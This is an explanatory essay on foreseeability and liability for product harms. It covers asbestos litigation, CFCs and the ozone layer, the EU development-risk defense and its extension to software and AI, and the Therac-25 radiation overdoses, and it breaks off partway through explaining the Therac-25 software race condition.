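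The majority's account of what people knew is still easier to defend. The evidence for an earlier date consists largely of general statements that asbestos dust was dangerous, and almost all of them were about asbestosis in people who worked with asbestos.

The 2024 appeals extended this reasoning. The families of two men who had died of mesothelioma both lost. Thomas White was a hospital laboratory technician from 1949 to 1960 and used soft asbestos mats under Bunsen burners. The trial judge found that he was exposed for no more than 12 minutes a day, at an average of 0.02 to 0.05 fibers per milliliter of air. The first official British guideline, published in 1960, was 30 fibers per milliliter, at least 600 times as high. Derek Cuthbert swept up on a building site for perhaps ten minutes a day in the late 1950s.

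The claimants' lawyers had argued that employers in the 1950s knew asbestos could kill and did not know of any safe level, so they should have kept exposure as low as possible. An English judge had said much the same in 1995, and the appeal court quoted him in 2001 when it held Shell liable for two ship's engineers who had regularly been exposed to dense clouds of dust between 1951 and 1961. Stuart-Smith accepted the Shell result because the engineers' exposure was heavy enough to risk asbestosis, but he rejected the wider principle. He wrote that a risk does not become foreseeable "simply because hindsight shows that it has not been ...".

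Frances Kelsey had treated missing evidence in the opposite way when she refused to approve thalidomide. But she was deciding whether to let a new drug onto the market, while the Court of Appeal was deciding whether a hospital had been careless with ordinary laboratory equipment. It would be harsh to expect a hospital to doubt a safety threshold that the factory inspectorate accepted. A manufacturer has less of an excuse, because Borel's rule would require it to investigate whether the threshold was right. The dust datum was provisional from the beginning and was based on asbestosis alone.

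Even so, a conscientious manufacturer might not have discovered the danger of light exposure to asbestos much before 1960. Mesothelioma is rare and takes decades to develop, so tests on mice or a few years of medical checks might have revealed nothing. The company would have had to follow workers and their neighbors for most of their lives.

### Claims, payments and bankruptcies

Asbestos litigation went on to cost far more than the $79,436 that the jury awarded in Borel's case. Stephen Carroll and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, estimated in 2005 that about 730,000 people had filed asbestos claims in the United States by the end of 2002. They had sued at least 8,400 companies and other organizations. Defendants and insurers had spent about $70 billion, of which around 42 percent went to claimants and the rest to lawyers and other legal costs. By mid-2004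 at least 73 companies had gone bankrupt.

Johns-Manville filed for bankruptcy on August 26, 1982, seven weeks after the Beshada ruling, although it already faced thousands of lawsuits. A trust took over its asbestos debts and began paying claims in 1988, but soon ran short of money. From 2001 it paid 5 percent of the value of each claim, so people who fell ill later bore most of the loss that Pashman had wanted to spare them.

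## CFCs, 1928–1988: a harm unknown for over forty years

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) damaged the ozone layer, miles overhead, and chemists did not work out how until 1974. Asbestos manufacturers could have discovered much of the danger of their product by following the health of the people who used it, but CFC manufacturers could not, because people who handled these gases normally stayed healthy. The harm was almost certainly unforeseeable when CFCs first went on sale. But DuPont, the largest manufacturer, kept making them for more than a decade after the 1974 warning, which is harder to excuse.

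### A gas that was safe to breathe

Early refrigerators ran on gases such as ammonia, methyl chloride and sulfur dioxide. According to Edelmann's *The Life and Legacy of Thomas Midgley Jr*, the smallest leak could cause serious illness or death. General Motors owned the refrigerator maker Frigidaire, and in 1928 or 1930 (accounts differ) GM's Charles Kettering asked Thomas Midgley, who had developed leaded gasoline, to find something safer. Kettering recalled in a radio talk, *Twice in a Lifetime*, that the new gas had to be non-flammable, non-toxic, non-irritating and cheap.

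According to EBSCO, an error in a reference book apparently led Midgley's team to consider fluorine. Fluorine on its own is violently reactive, but its bond with carbon is very strong. The team settled on dichlorodifluoromethane, or CFC-12, which has two chlorine and two fluorine atoms attached to one carbon atom. Invention & Technology reports that they tested each candidate for boiling point, flammability and toxicity. Salem Press notes that only one of their samples of a key ingredient was pure, and they happened to use it first. The others gave off toxic gases, which might have led the team to abandon the idea if they had started with those.

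CFC-12 was safe because it was stable. It hardly reacted with anything, so it did not burn, corrode pipes or poison people as the older refrigerants did. The Geophysical Institute's *Ozone Holes and Good Intentions* describes how Midgley inhaled some at a meeting of the American Chemical Society in 1930 and blew out a candle with it. Unlike his demonstration with the lead additive, this one was fair, though it showed only that the gas was not flammable or immediately poisonous.

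General Motors and DuPont formed a joint company to make the gas. Manufacturers later put CFCs into air conditioners, spray cans, insulating foam and cleaning fluids, and by the early 1970s the world was producing nearly a million tons a year. Most of it eventually escaped into the air. Kettering's specifications covered the safety of people near a refrigerator, but not what happened to the gas after it leaked.

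### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. Most of it is in the stratosphere, between about 9 and 19 miles up, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer. CFCs destroy it in four steps:

1. The gas survives in the lower air. It barely dissolves in rain, and it does not react with the molecules that clean most pollutants out of the atmosphere. Over several years, air currents carry it into the stratosphere.
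2. Ultraviolet light breaks it up. The ozone layer keeps the shortest wavelengths away from the ground, but they are present higher up and have enough energy to split off a chlorine atom (Cl).
3. The chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule:

   Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

4. A loose oxygen atom then frees the chlorine:

   ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Adding the last two reactions gives O₃ + O → 2 O₂. The chlorine atom is a catalyst, so it is left unchanged and can destroy as many as 100,000 ozone molecules before it ends up in a compound that sinks into the lower air and washes out in rain. At that rate, the chlorine in about four ounces of CFC-12 could destroy roughly ten tons of ozone. Sunlight continually makes new ozone, so the layer becomes thinner and then stabilizes instead of disappearing.

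The stability that made CFCs safe indoors also made them dangerous, because a less stable gas would have broken down before it reached the ozone layer.

### Could anyone have found this out in 1930?

Some of the necessary facts were already available, including one that looks quite damning in isolation.

| What a chemist needed to know | The position in 1930 |
|---|---|
| Ozone high in the air blocks ultraviolet light | Known. French physicists had measured the layer in 1913, although many scientists placed it far too high. |
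| Chlorine can destroy ozone | Known from laboratory experiments with chlorine gas and light. |
| Ultraviolet light can split chlorine off a CFC | Not measured, but chemists could have tested it. |
| CFCs survive long enough to reach the stratosphere | Unknown. No instrument could detect such small traces in the air. |
| A catalyst can thin the ozone layer | Unknown. Scientists were only beginning to explain how the layer formed, and proposed the first catalytic cycle for it in 1950. |
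| People will release CFCs in huge quantities | Unknown. The gas was a new refrigerant, and CFC spray cans did not yet exist. |

A very imaginative chemist might have put the first three facts together and suggested that CFCs could harm the ozone layer. But nobody could have tested the suggestion or said whether the effect would matter. Such a guess would not have given even an unusually careful company a reason to hold back a gas that could save lives. The CFC case is much closer to the imaginary floor adhesive, whose dangerous reaction nobody had discovered, than to Massengill's elixir.

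The excuse weakened as production grew and instruments improved. In the late 1950s, the British scientist James Lovelock invented a detector that could pick up minute traces of chlorine compounds. He used it to find CFCs in the air over Ireland in 1971, and then across the Atlantic. His figures suggested that most of the CFC-11 (a close relative of CFC-12) ever released was still in the air. He nevertheless wrote in 1973 that the gases posed "no conceivable hazard".

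DuPont was less certain, and in 1972 it invited other manufacturers to a meeting about what happened to CFCs in the environment. The industry then began paying for research. DuPont deserves some credit for asking the right question before there was any public pressure. It could have asked ten years earlier, when the detector already existed and production was growing quickly. But much of the chemistry of the stratosphere was unknown until about 1970, so an earlier inquiry would probably have found that CFCs were building up, but not why that mattered.

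### The warning and DuPont's pledge

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, began studying what happened to CFCs in the atmosphere in the fall of 1973. They considered every process they could think of that might remove the gases from the lower air, and found none that worked fast enough. They then calculated what would happen in the stratosphere, and about three months into the work they realized that CFCs would destroy ozone there. They published the finding in *Nature* in June 1974. They soon estimated that continued production at the 1972 rate would eventually destroy between 7 and 13 percent of the ozone layer.

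This early warning described how CFCs could destroy ozone, but nobody had yet measured any loss. The industry replied that the theory was unproven. DuPont told Congress in 1974 that it would stop producing CFCs if credible evidence showed that they threatened people's health, and it repeated the promise in newspaper advertisements in 1975.

The pledge resembled Robert Kehoe's promise about leaded gasoline, since DuPont itself would decide what counted as credible evidence. It was also flawed because CFCs can stay in the air for a century or more, so stopping after the damage became measurable would leave decades of further damage.

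This time, others acted before there was proof. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), a UN agency, issued its first global statement on the risk in 1975 (WMO, 2025). The National Academy of Sciences broadly supported the theory in 1976, and in 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans, which many consumers had already stopped buying. Spray cans accounted for about half of American use, and other propellants or a simple pump could replace the gas at little cost, so the burden of this precaution, in Learned Hand's terms, was small.

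CFCs were harder to replace in refrigerators and air conditioners, because nobody had a good substitute ready. In 1980 the EPA proposed limiting total CFC production. Manufacturers and users formed the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to oppose the proposal. They argued that the science was too uncertain and that American limits would achieve little if other countries kept producing CFCs. The EPA did not go ahead under the Reagan administration, and at about the same time DuPont stopped most of its research on substitutes.

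### The ozone hole and the Montreal Protocol

In May 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their station fell sharply every spring. By 1984 the October average was more than a third lower than in the 1960s. None of the models had predicted this. Molina and Rowland had expected ozone to thin gradually, mostly at much higher altitudes. The difference turned out to involve clouds that form in the extreme cold of the Antarctic stratosphere. NOAA (2026), the US ocean and atmosphere agency, explains that chlorine's interaction with the cloud particles enables ozone destruction.

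The ozone hole shows why it matters to distinguish a class of harm from an instance of it. After 1974, the manufacturers could truthfully say they had not foreseen a hole over Antarctica, but they could not say the same about ozone loss.

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on September 16, 1987. It required industrial countries to freeze CFC production and then halve it by the end of the 1990s. Scientists were still flying research aircraft into the ozone hole that month to find out whether chlorine had caused it, so the negotiators acted on a strong suspicion, much as the appeals court had allowed the EPA to do with lead.

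DuPont and the Alliance had endorsed international limits in 1986, but DuPont still resisted a complete phaseout. In February 1988 three US senators reminded the company of its pledge. Its chairman, Richard Heckert, replied on March 4 that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. On March 15 an international panel organized by NASA reported that ozone had also declined over the heavily populated parts of the Northern Hemisphere. Nine days later DuPont announced that it would gradually phase out its production of CFCs. Later amendments turned the treaty's cuts into a complete phaseout, which took effect in industrial countries in 1996.

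### Who deserves the blame?

CFC makers never faced anything like the asbestos lawsuits. A thinner ozone layer lets through more ultraviolet light, which causes more skin cancers, but a patient cannot show that a particular tumor came from ozone loss and not from ordinary sunshine. Even with that proof, the patient would have to sue the whole industry, because the companies' gases had mixed throughout the atmosphere. The public also had less reason to be angry than in the thalidomide case. People kept their refrigerators, and the largest manufacturer eventually supported the Montreal Protocol, which worked.

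Much of the popular blame has fallen on Midgley, who died in 1944. In 2023 the New York Times titled an article about him *The Brilliant Inventor Who Made Two of History's Biggest Mistakes*. Pearson objects to this "supercilious" view, because Midgley did not know what CFCs would do to the atmosphere and was trying to improve people's lives. That is a good defense of his work on CFCs, but not of his work on leaded gasoline, which several scientists had warned him about.

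The people who ran the industry between 1974 and 1988 are much better candidates for blame. From 1974 they had a specific explanation of how CFCs could destroy ozone, and the National Academy of Sciences supported it in 1976. Manufacturers probably made more CFCs during those 14 years than in all the years before. The most damaging fact is that DuPont stopped most of its work on substitutes around 1981. In 1986 it said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulations created a market for them. If it had kept working on them, it might already have had them by then.

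DuPont's best reply is that the science was uncertain. The Academy's estimate of the eventual ozone loss rose from about 7 percent in 1976 to 16 percent in 1979, then fell to between 2 and 4 percent by 1984. A company reading the 1984 estimate could reasonably have thought the danger was shrinking. But this doesn't explain why DuPont cut its research around 1981, when the threat of regulation had receded but the most recent estimate was still 16 percent.

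A second, more convincing reply is that substitutes cost several times as much as CFCs, so a company that switched alone would have lost its customers to competitors and done little for the ozone layer. DuPont made only about a quarter of the world's supply. This is a good argument for asking governments to restrict every producer, but the industry spent the early 1980s opposing such restrictions. By the time DuPont changed its position, it was well placed to profit from selling substitutes.

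DuPont still behaved better than Grünenthal or the asbestos companies. There is no comparable record of it hiding injuries, and the industry paid for independent research, some of which supported Molina and Rowland. It was defensible to wait for the Academy's review in 1976, but not to lobby against limits while neglecting substitutes. The governments that gave way to the lobbying share the responsibility.

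### The ozone layer now

The countries in the treaty have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that administers it. But the gases already in the air will take decades to disappear. The UN's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022) projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 across most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The summary of the 2026 edition has been published, and the full report is due at the end of the year.

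The ozone hole varies a lot with the weather. In 2025 it was one of the least severe in over two decades (WMO, 2026), but in 2026 it was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA attributes the 2026 hole's size to unusually strong winds circling Antarctica and still expects recovery later this century.

The treaty also exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw materials for other products, because experts wrongly expected only 0.5 percent to escape and production to decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) found that emissions are far higher than expected. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that about 3.6 percent now escapes, and that use of these raw materials rose by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024. At current rates, this could delay the ozone layer's recovery outside the polar regions and the tropics by about seven years.

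## The legal defense for undiscoverable defects, 1977–2026

The chemists who introduced CFCs could not have discovered what the gas would do to the ozone layer. In the 1970s, European governments began arguing about who should pay when an undiscoverable danger injures someone. They agreed in a 1985 directive that a producer must pay for harm caused by its defective products, even if it was careful, unless it can prove that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Lawyers call this exception the development-risk defense. A new directive keeps the defense on stricter terms and extends these rules to software and AI from December 9, 2026.

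### A compromise after thalidomide

The thalidomide families had struggled to prove that the manufacturers were at fault. Under strict liability, they would have had to prove only the damage, the defect and the link between the two. West Germany's 1976 law on medicines went further and made drug companies liable for dangers they could not have discovered, as Izquierdo Grau notes in *The Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age*. In 1977 the Council of Europe, which is separate from the European Union, opened for signature a treaty that would have applied strict liability to products in general, with no exception for undiscoverable defects. Too few countries ratified it for it to take effect.

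The first draft of the European directive, published in 1976, had no such exception either. In 1979 the European Parliament proposed adding one. Governments disagreed about it, and the directive needed their unanimous consent. As a compromise, the final text, Directive 85/374/EEC, included the defense in Article 7(e) but let each country exclude it under Article 15(1)(b).

This was an odd result for a reform that thalidomide had helped bring about. Grünenthal still maintained in 2012 that its tests could not have detected the danger to unborn children, which is close to what Article 7(e) requires a producer to prove. A British royal commission under Lord Pearson had warned in 1978 that the victims of another thalidomide might go uncompensated if the law made this exception. The defense might have failed for Grünenthal, since Frank Berger had tested another sedative on breeding rats by 1954.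 But the families would have faced a long argument about what scientists could have discovered in 1957.

### Innovation, insurance and the injured

Liability usually makes products safer because companies can avoid paying damages by taking precautions. Companies cannot take precautions against a danger that nobody can discover, so supporters of the defense argue that liability for such dangers raises costs without preventing injuries. Most of the extra cost would fall on new products, since years of use have already revealed most of the dangers of old ones.

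Supporters also say these risks are hard to insure. Insurers base premiums on past claims, and a new product has none. A design defect affects every unit sold, so the claims arrive together, whereas car accidents happen at a fairly steady rate.

The main argument against the defense is that excusing the producer leaves the loss with the people who happened to get hurt. They were in effect part of an experiment they hadn't agreed to, while the producer kept the profits and everyone else benefited from the product. They are also even less able than the producer to insure against an unknown danger. Justice Pashman made a further point in New Jersey's asbestos litigation, that what is discoverable depends partly on how much an industry spends on research.

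The German law on medicines is good evidence that insurers can handle liability for undiscoverable defects. It caps the damages and requires drug companies to arrange cover in advance, and Germany still has a large drug industry. The claim about innovation is harder to test. Finland has long excluded the defense, but companies design products for the whole European market, so one small country's rule probably has little effect on what they develop.

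Most defects are discoverable, so the defense matters mainly in rare disasters, when one unknown danger injures thousands of people. In these disasters, victims most need a solvent company to pay them, but the compensation is also most likely to bankrupt a small company.

### What the producer has to prove

Britain reworded the defense in its Consumer Protection Act 1987. A producer could escape liability if, given the knowledge at the time, a producer of similar products could not "be expected to have discovered the defect". The European Commission objected that this turned strict liability back into negligence, because a company could defend itself by showing it had taken its industry's standard precautions.

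The European Court of Justice ruled against the Commission in *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997), finding no evidence that British courts would read the Act as the Commission feared. But the judges also explained what Article 7(e) requires, and their test is much stricter than the British wording suggests.

The court looks at the objective state of knowledge and presumes that the producer was informed of it, whatever the producer actually knew. A small firm with one chemist therefore has to meet the same standard as a multinational.

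The defense depends on scientific and technical knowledge from any industry or university, "including the most advanced level of such knowledge", so industry custom is irrelevant too. De Havilland would have found it harder to defend itself under this rule than at the Comet inquiry, where following good practice helped to excuse it even though better methods existed.

The knowledge must also have been accessible when the producer put the product into circulation. Giuseppe Tesauro, the Advocate General who advised the court on the case, had illustrated this with two imaginary researchers. An American academic publishes a discovery in an international journal in English. An academic in Manchuria publishes a similar discovery in Chinese, in a local journal that does not circulate outside the region. Tesauro thought a European manufacturer should know about the American article but could not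 reasonably be expected to know about the Manchurian one.

The judges adopted the accessibility requirement but left national courts to work out the details. The Manchurian excuse has weakened since 1997 because, as Izquierdo Grau points out, machine translation makes foreign research much easier to read. A company could still plausibly use it for a paper journal that nobody has scanned.

Tesauro also thought that a single expert's warning could defeat the defense, even if most other experts disagreed. On that view, a CFC manufacturer could not have relied on the defense after Molina and Rowland published their theory in *Nature* in 1974. This standard is demanding, because someone has probably criticized almost every new product. But the defense is for dangers that nobody could have discovered, and a company that has read a credible warning can investigate it or stop selling the product.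 The judges did not say whether one expert's warning is enough.

### Infected blood: a known risk that no test could find

Doctors learned in the 1970s that donated blood sometimes carried a form of hepatitis that was neither type A nor type B. Nobody could tell which bags were infected until scientists identified the hepatitis C virus and developed a test. Britain began screening all donations in September 1991. People who had caught hepatitis C from transfusions since March 1, 1988, when the Consumer Protection Act came into force, sued the blood authorities.

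In *A and Others v The National Blood Authority and Others* (2001), Mr Justice Burton of the High Court first had to decide whether infected blood was defective, which under the 1985 directive meant less safe than people were entitled to expect. The authorities argued that he should consider that they could not avoid the risk. He refused, according to the law firm CMS's *The Hepatitis C case*. On the day of the judgment, a civil servant, Lister (2001), told a health minister that, according to the judge, the public could expect blood to be "100% safe".

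The authorities then relied on the development-risk defense, arguing that even the most advanced science could not have found the virus in a particular bag. Burton rejected this argument, holding that the defense applies only while the existence of the defect is undiscoverable. Once the producer knows, or should know, that some of its products carry the defect, it supplies them at its own risk, even if it cannot tell which ones are affected.

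Courts in other countries had disagreed with each other about this. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had taken the same view in 1995, when a mineral water bottle exploded and injured a child. But in 1999 an Amsterdam court had let a blood supplier use the defense in a case about HIV, because the available tests could not detect the virus in a recently infected donor.

Burton's ruling is harsh on the blood service, which could hardly stop supplying blood, and it probably did little to make blood safer before a test existed. But it makes sense as a way of sharing losses, because everyone who needs a transfusion benefits from the blood supply, while only a few patients catch the disease. Mondaq's *Hepatitis C Judgment* (2001) estimated the compensation for the 114 successful claimants at more than £6 million, or about £53,000 each. A national health service can absorb that loss far more easily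 than the patients could.

The alternative rule, under which the defense covered every fault that a producer could not detect in individual items, would also have created a bad incentive. A company that knew one in 10,000 of its products was dangerous could have kept selling them without paying the people they injured, and it would have had a reason not to develop a test.

### The floor adhesive, element by element

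Suppose a buyer in an EU country sues over a tin of the imaginary floor adhesive that gives off a lung-scarring vapor in damp rooms. The tin went on sale in March 2000. If the buyer proves the injury, the defect and the causal link, the company then has to prove the defense.

| What was true in March 2000 | Does the defense succeed? |
|---|---|
| The company's own chemists had never heard of the vapor | Not on that ground, because the company's own knowledge is irrelevant |
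| No adhesive maker tested its products in damp conditions | Not on that ground, because industry custom is irrelevant |
| A toxicologist had described the vapor in an international journal | No |
| The only study was in a local journal that did not circulate abroad | Probably |
| A rival had discovered the vapor and kept its results secret | Probably, because the knowledge was not accessible |
| No chemist had discovered the reaction, and no instrument could detect the vapor | Yes |
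| The company knew that one tin in 10,000 gave off the vapor, but could not tell which | No |

The defense also depends on when the product was sold. If the toxicologist published in 2004, the defense could succeed for a tin sold in 2003 and fail for an identical tin sold in 2005.

The test works poorly when research is kept secret. The American asbestos companies that withheld from publication the cancer findings of their mouse experiments could not have called their own results inaccessible, but hiding those results would have strengthened the defense of every other asbestos manufacturer.

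The hardest case is one where a damp-chamber test would have revealed the vapor, but nobody anywhere had run it. The wording of Article 7(e) favors the buyer, because existing knowledge would have enabled someone to discover the defect. The company would reply that nobody had any reason to look. The 1997 judgment does not settle this, but the burden of proof is on the company, so it should lose if the judge is unsure.

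### Countries that excluded the defense

Finland and Luxembourg excluded the defense for all products. Other countries excluded it only for products that could injure many people at once. According to Izquierdo Grau, Spain did so for medicines and food, and France and Germany for blood products and pharmaceuticals. All three countries had experienced disasters with such products: thalidomide in Germany, HIV-contaminated blood in France, and toxic cooking oil in Spain, which made thousands of people ill in 1981.

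In 2022 the European Commission proposed a new directive that would have required every country to allow the defense. Most organizations that took part in the public consultation had opposed abolishing it. But national governments wanted to keep their exceptions, and in 2023 they asked for the right to exclude the defense for particular categories of product. The final directive gives them that right.

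### The new directive and control through updates

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 directive for products that first go on the market or into service after December 8, 2026. (The original text said after December 9, which left products launched on that day covered by neither directive. A correction in May 2026 closed the gap.)

The new directive defines software as a product, and its preamble confirms that this includes AI systems, whether they run on the customer's device or in the cloud. The directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

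Article 11(1)(e) keeps the development-risk defense but extends the period it covers. Under the 1985 directive, a court considered what people could have discovered when the producer put the product into circulation. A court may now also consider what they could have discovered while the product was "within the manufacturer's control". Under Article 4(5), a manufacturer has control as long as it can supply software updates, itself or through someone else.

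A hypothetical company sells a heating controller in January 2027 that learns from its owner's habits. In 2029, researchers publish a paper showing that this kind of software can overheat a boiler, and in 2030 one of the controllers starts a fire. Under the old timing rule, a court would judge the company by what was discoverable in January 2027, and the company might escape liability. Under the new rule, it would probably be liable, because it could have sent an update after the paper appeared. Software companies can often repair products they have already sold, which CFC and asbestos manufacturers could not do.

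Article 11(1)(e) refers to knowledge when the product went on the market "or" during the period of control, so a company might claim that it can choose the earlier date. That would make the change pointless for most software. The preamble does not settle the question, because only the period of control appears in its reason for the defense, but both alternatives appear in its discussion of national exceptions. A court will probably take the stricter view, but none has ruled yet.

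A manufacturer can normally also escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. Article 11(2) removes that excuse when the cause is software, an update, or a missing safety update, if the cause was within the manufacturer's control. According to the preamble, a company that makes a product capable of "unexpected behaviour" should still be liable for any harm that results. This does not settle whether the defense for undiscoverable defects could protect an AI developer.

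The directive links control to updates but does not oblige anyone to provide them, so a company might try to limit its liability by giving up the ability to update its older products. Customers would then have less safe products and a weaker claim.

Other changes make it easier for the injured person to prove a claim. A court can order the company to disclose relevant documents, and it presumes that the product was defective if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the claimant needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The preamble gives the example of someone who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. Under these rules, the thalidomide defendants' demand for proof of a biological mechanism would be much less useful against a claim for compensation.

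Claims normally expire ten years after the product goes on the market, or 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. Even the longer period would have been too short for Teresa Maguire, whose doctors diagnosed her mesothelioma about 35 years after she washed asbestos dust out of her husband's clothes.

### National exceptions and late laws

Under Article 18, a country that already excludes the defense can keep its exclusion, however broad, if it notifies the Commission by December 9, 2026. A new exclusion must be limited to specific categories of product, serve the public interest and go no further than necessary. The country must also notify the Commission and wait up to six months for its opinion. Finland can therefore keep excluding the defense for all products, but a country that now allows the defense could not abolish it completely.

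Most countries whose plans are known are keeping the defense. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026) lists nine: Croatia, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Germany, Hungary, the Netherlands, Slovakia and Sweden. Hungary restricts the defense for medicines that patients used as instructed, and Germany excludes genetically engineered products from it, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Germany also leaves certain medicines under a separate law.

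Countries had until December 9, 2026, to pass the necessary laws, and many were late. In August, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve others had drafts, seven had taken only initial steps, and five had made no known public progress. Two of those five, Luxembourg and Spain, must notify the Commission of their exclusions if they want to keep them.

Germany passed its law on October 8. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria had a draft but had not sent parliament a government bill by December 4. The directive does not apply directly in member states, so people injured by software in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on older national rules for a while.

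### The AI liability directive that Europe dropped

Under the product directive, only individuals can claim compensation, not companies, and only for death, injury, damage to property, or the loss of data they do not use for work. Someone who loses a job because of a discriminatory hiring program would have to sue under other laws, most of which require proof of fault.

In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive to make such claims easier. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that the company's fault caused the harm. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

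On October 22, 2026, members of the European Parliament argued about reviving the withdrawn AI liability rules, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Arba Kokalari of the center-right replied that the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI safety, already provided a full set of rules. But that law mostly sets out what companies must do before and after they release a system, and does not give an injured person a general right to compensation.

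The product directive has a clearer gap for harm during testing. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service, so a developer could argue that the directive doesn't cover an unreleased model. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a liability law that includes testing and development. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reports that recent incidents involving AI agents have intensified the debate over who should be responsible for the harm they cause, including harm before commercial release.

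## Therac-25, 1985–1993: overdoses the manufacturer called impossible

Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer, gave six patients massive overdoses of radiation. Three of them died from the effects. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), repeatedly told hospitals that the machine could not have caused such injuries.

Nobody officially investigated the Therac-25 accidents, as Nancy Leveson, a software safety specialist, notes in *Medical Devices*. She and Clark Turner, a lawyer and computer scientist, pieced together the fullest account from lawsuits, letters and government files. Their 1993 paper, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, found that the machine's safety depended almost entirely on its software, and that the manufacturer, AECL, had left the software out of its first safety analysis.

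### Two beams and one turntable

The Therac-25 treated patients in two ways. For shallow tumors, it used a beam of electrons, which magnets swept back and forth to spread the dose over a safe area. For deeper tumors, it fired the electrons at a target that converted them into X-rays, and a cone-shaped filter evened out the X-ray beam. The filter absorbed so much of the beam that X-ray mode needed about 100 times as much electron current as electron mode. A rotating turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. The turntable also had a third position, with a mirror and a lamp, for lining up the patient while the beam was off.

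The main hazard of such a machine is firing the beam at X-ray strength while the target and filter are out of the way. AECL's earlier Therac-20 had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks that kept the beam off if something was out of place. In the Therac-25, AECL relied on software for much of this protection and left out some of the hardware safeguards. One programmer had written the software over several years, adapting code from older machines and apparently documenting very little of it.

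### Six overdoses

Hospitals had installed 11 of the machines, five in the United States and six in Canada. A typical treatment delivers about 200 rads (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation). Later estimates for five of the six overdoses were about 8,000 rads or more.

| Place and date | Harm | AECL's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Marietta, Georgia, June 1985 | Lost a breast and the use of an arm and shoulder | Said the beam could not have failed to spread |
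| Hamilton, Ontario, July 1985 | Severe hip damage; died of cancer that November | Blamed a faulty switch |
| Yakima, Washington, December 1985 | Chronic skin ulcer that needed grafts | Said that neither a malfunction nor an operator could have caused it |
| Tyler, Texas, March 1986 | Paralysis; died five months later | Said an overdose was impossible and suggested an electrical fault |
| Tyler, Texas, April 1986 | Brain damage; died three weeks later | Accepted that there was a software fault once the hospital had shown how to reproduce it |
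| Yakima, Washington, January 1987 | Burned chest; died in April, already terminally ill | Found a second software fault and warned other hospitals |

The operators had little chance of noticing an overdose. The intense beam overwhelmed the sensors that measured the dose, so they gave a low reading. At Tyler in March 1986, the screen showed 6 units delivered out of 202 and the message "Malfunction 54", which the operator's manual did not explain. Such messages were routine, and a therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. Many malfunctions only paused the machine, and the operator could resume treatment by pressing "P". The Tyler operator did so, and the machine fired again while her patient was trying to get up. She could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged that day and the intercom was broken.

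### How AECL dismissed the reports

Soon after the Marietta accident, the hospital's physicist, Tim Still, asked AECL whether the machine could fire its electron beam without spreading it. AECL's engineers called back three days later and said it could not. AECL later told the FDA that, apart from "some rather odd questions" from Still, it had heard nothing about an injury before the patient's lawsuit arrived in March 1986. According to a physicist at Tyler, the company had received official notice of the lawsuit in November 1985.

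After the Hamilton overdose, AECL's engineers could not reproduce the failure. They suspected one of the small switches that reported the turntable's position, redesigned that part of the system, and announced that the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer. Yet AECL admitted to the FDA that it could not be sure of the cause. It wrote to American hospitals asking them to check the turntable by eye, but did not mention that anyone had been hurt.

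AECL had based its figure for the improvement in safety on a switch failure that it had never confirmed, and the figure soon misled staff at a hospital in Yakima. When a patient there developed a striped burn, the staff considered many explanations and even X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. AECL sent them two pages of technical reasons why the Therac-25 could not be responsible, and added that there had apparently been no similar cases. The hospital's physicist later wrote that the staff had ruled out an overdose because of the claimed improvement in safety.

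Tyler's physicist, Fritz Hager, recalled that AECL also told him it knew of no other overdoses. Its engineers tested the machine for a day and found nothing. The hospital began using it again on April 7, and the second Tyler patient received his overdose four days later.

AECL modified its machines in response to the Hamilton report. But it dismissed the reports from Marietta, Yakima and the first Tyler accident, saying that the machine could not have caused the injuries, and it reassured Yakima and Tyler that it knew of no similar cases. This reasoning was circular, because AECL did not count the reports it had dismissed. Grünenthal had done much the same in 1959, when it told a neurologist that it had not heard of nerve damage from thalidomide.

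### Eight seconds at the console

Hager did not accept AECL's assurances a second time. He and the operator retraced what she had typed and, after much effort, made Malfunction 54 appear again. AECL could not reproduce it until he explained that it appeared only when someone edited the prescription very quickly.

The fault was a race condition, meaning that the result depended on which of several tasks, all running at once, finished first. Leveson and Turner reconstruct it from the description that AECL gave the FDA:

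1. The operator types "x" for X-ray by mistake and moves the cursor to the bottom of the screen. One part of the program looks up the settings for X-ray mode and begins adjusting the machine's bending magnets, which takes about eight seconds.
2. During those eight seconds the program is supposed to watch for changes to the prescription. But it switches off a marker after the first of several short delays, and from then on it ignores any changes.
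3. The operator notices the mistake, moves the cursor up, types "e" for electron and returns to the bottom, all before the magnets are ready. A different part of the program sees the correction and moves the turntable to the electron position.
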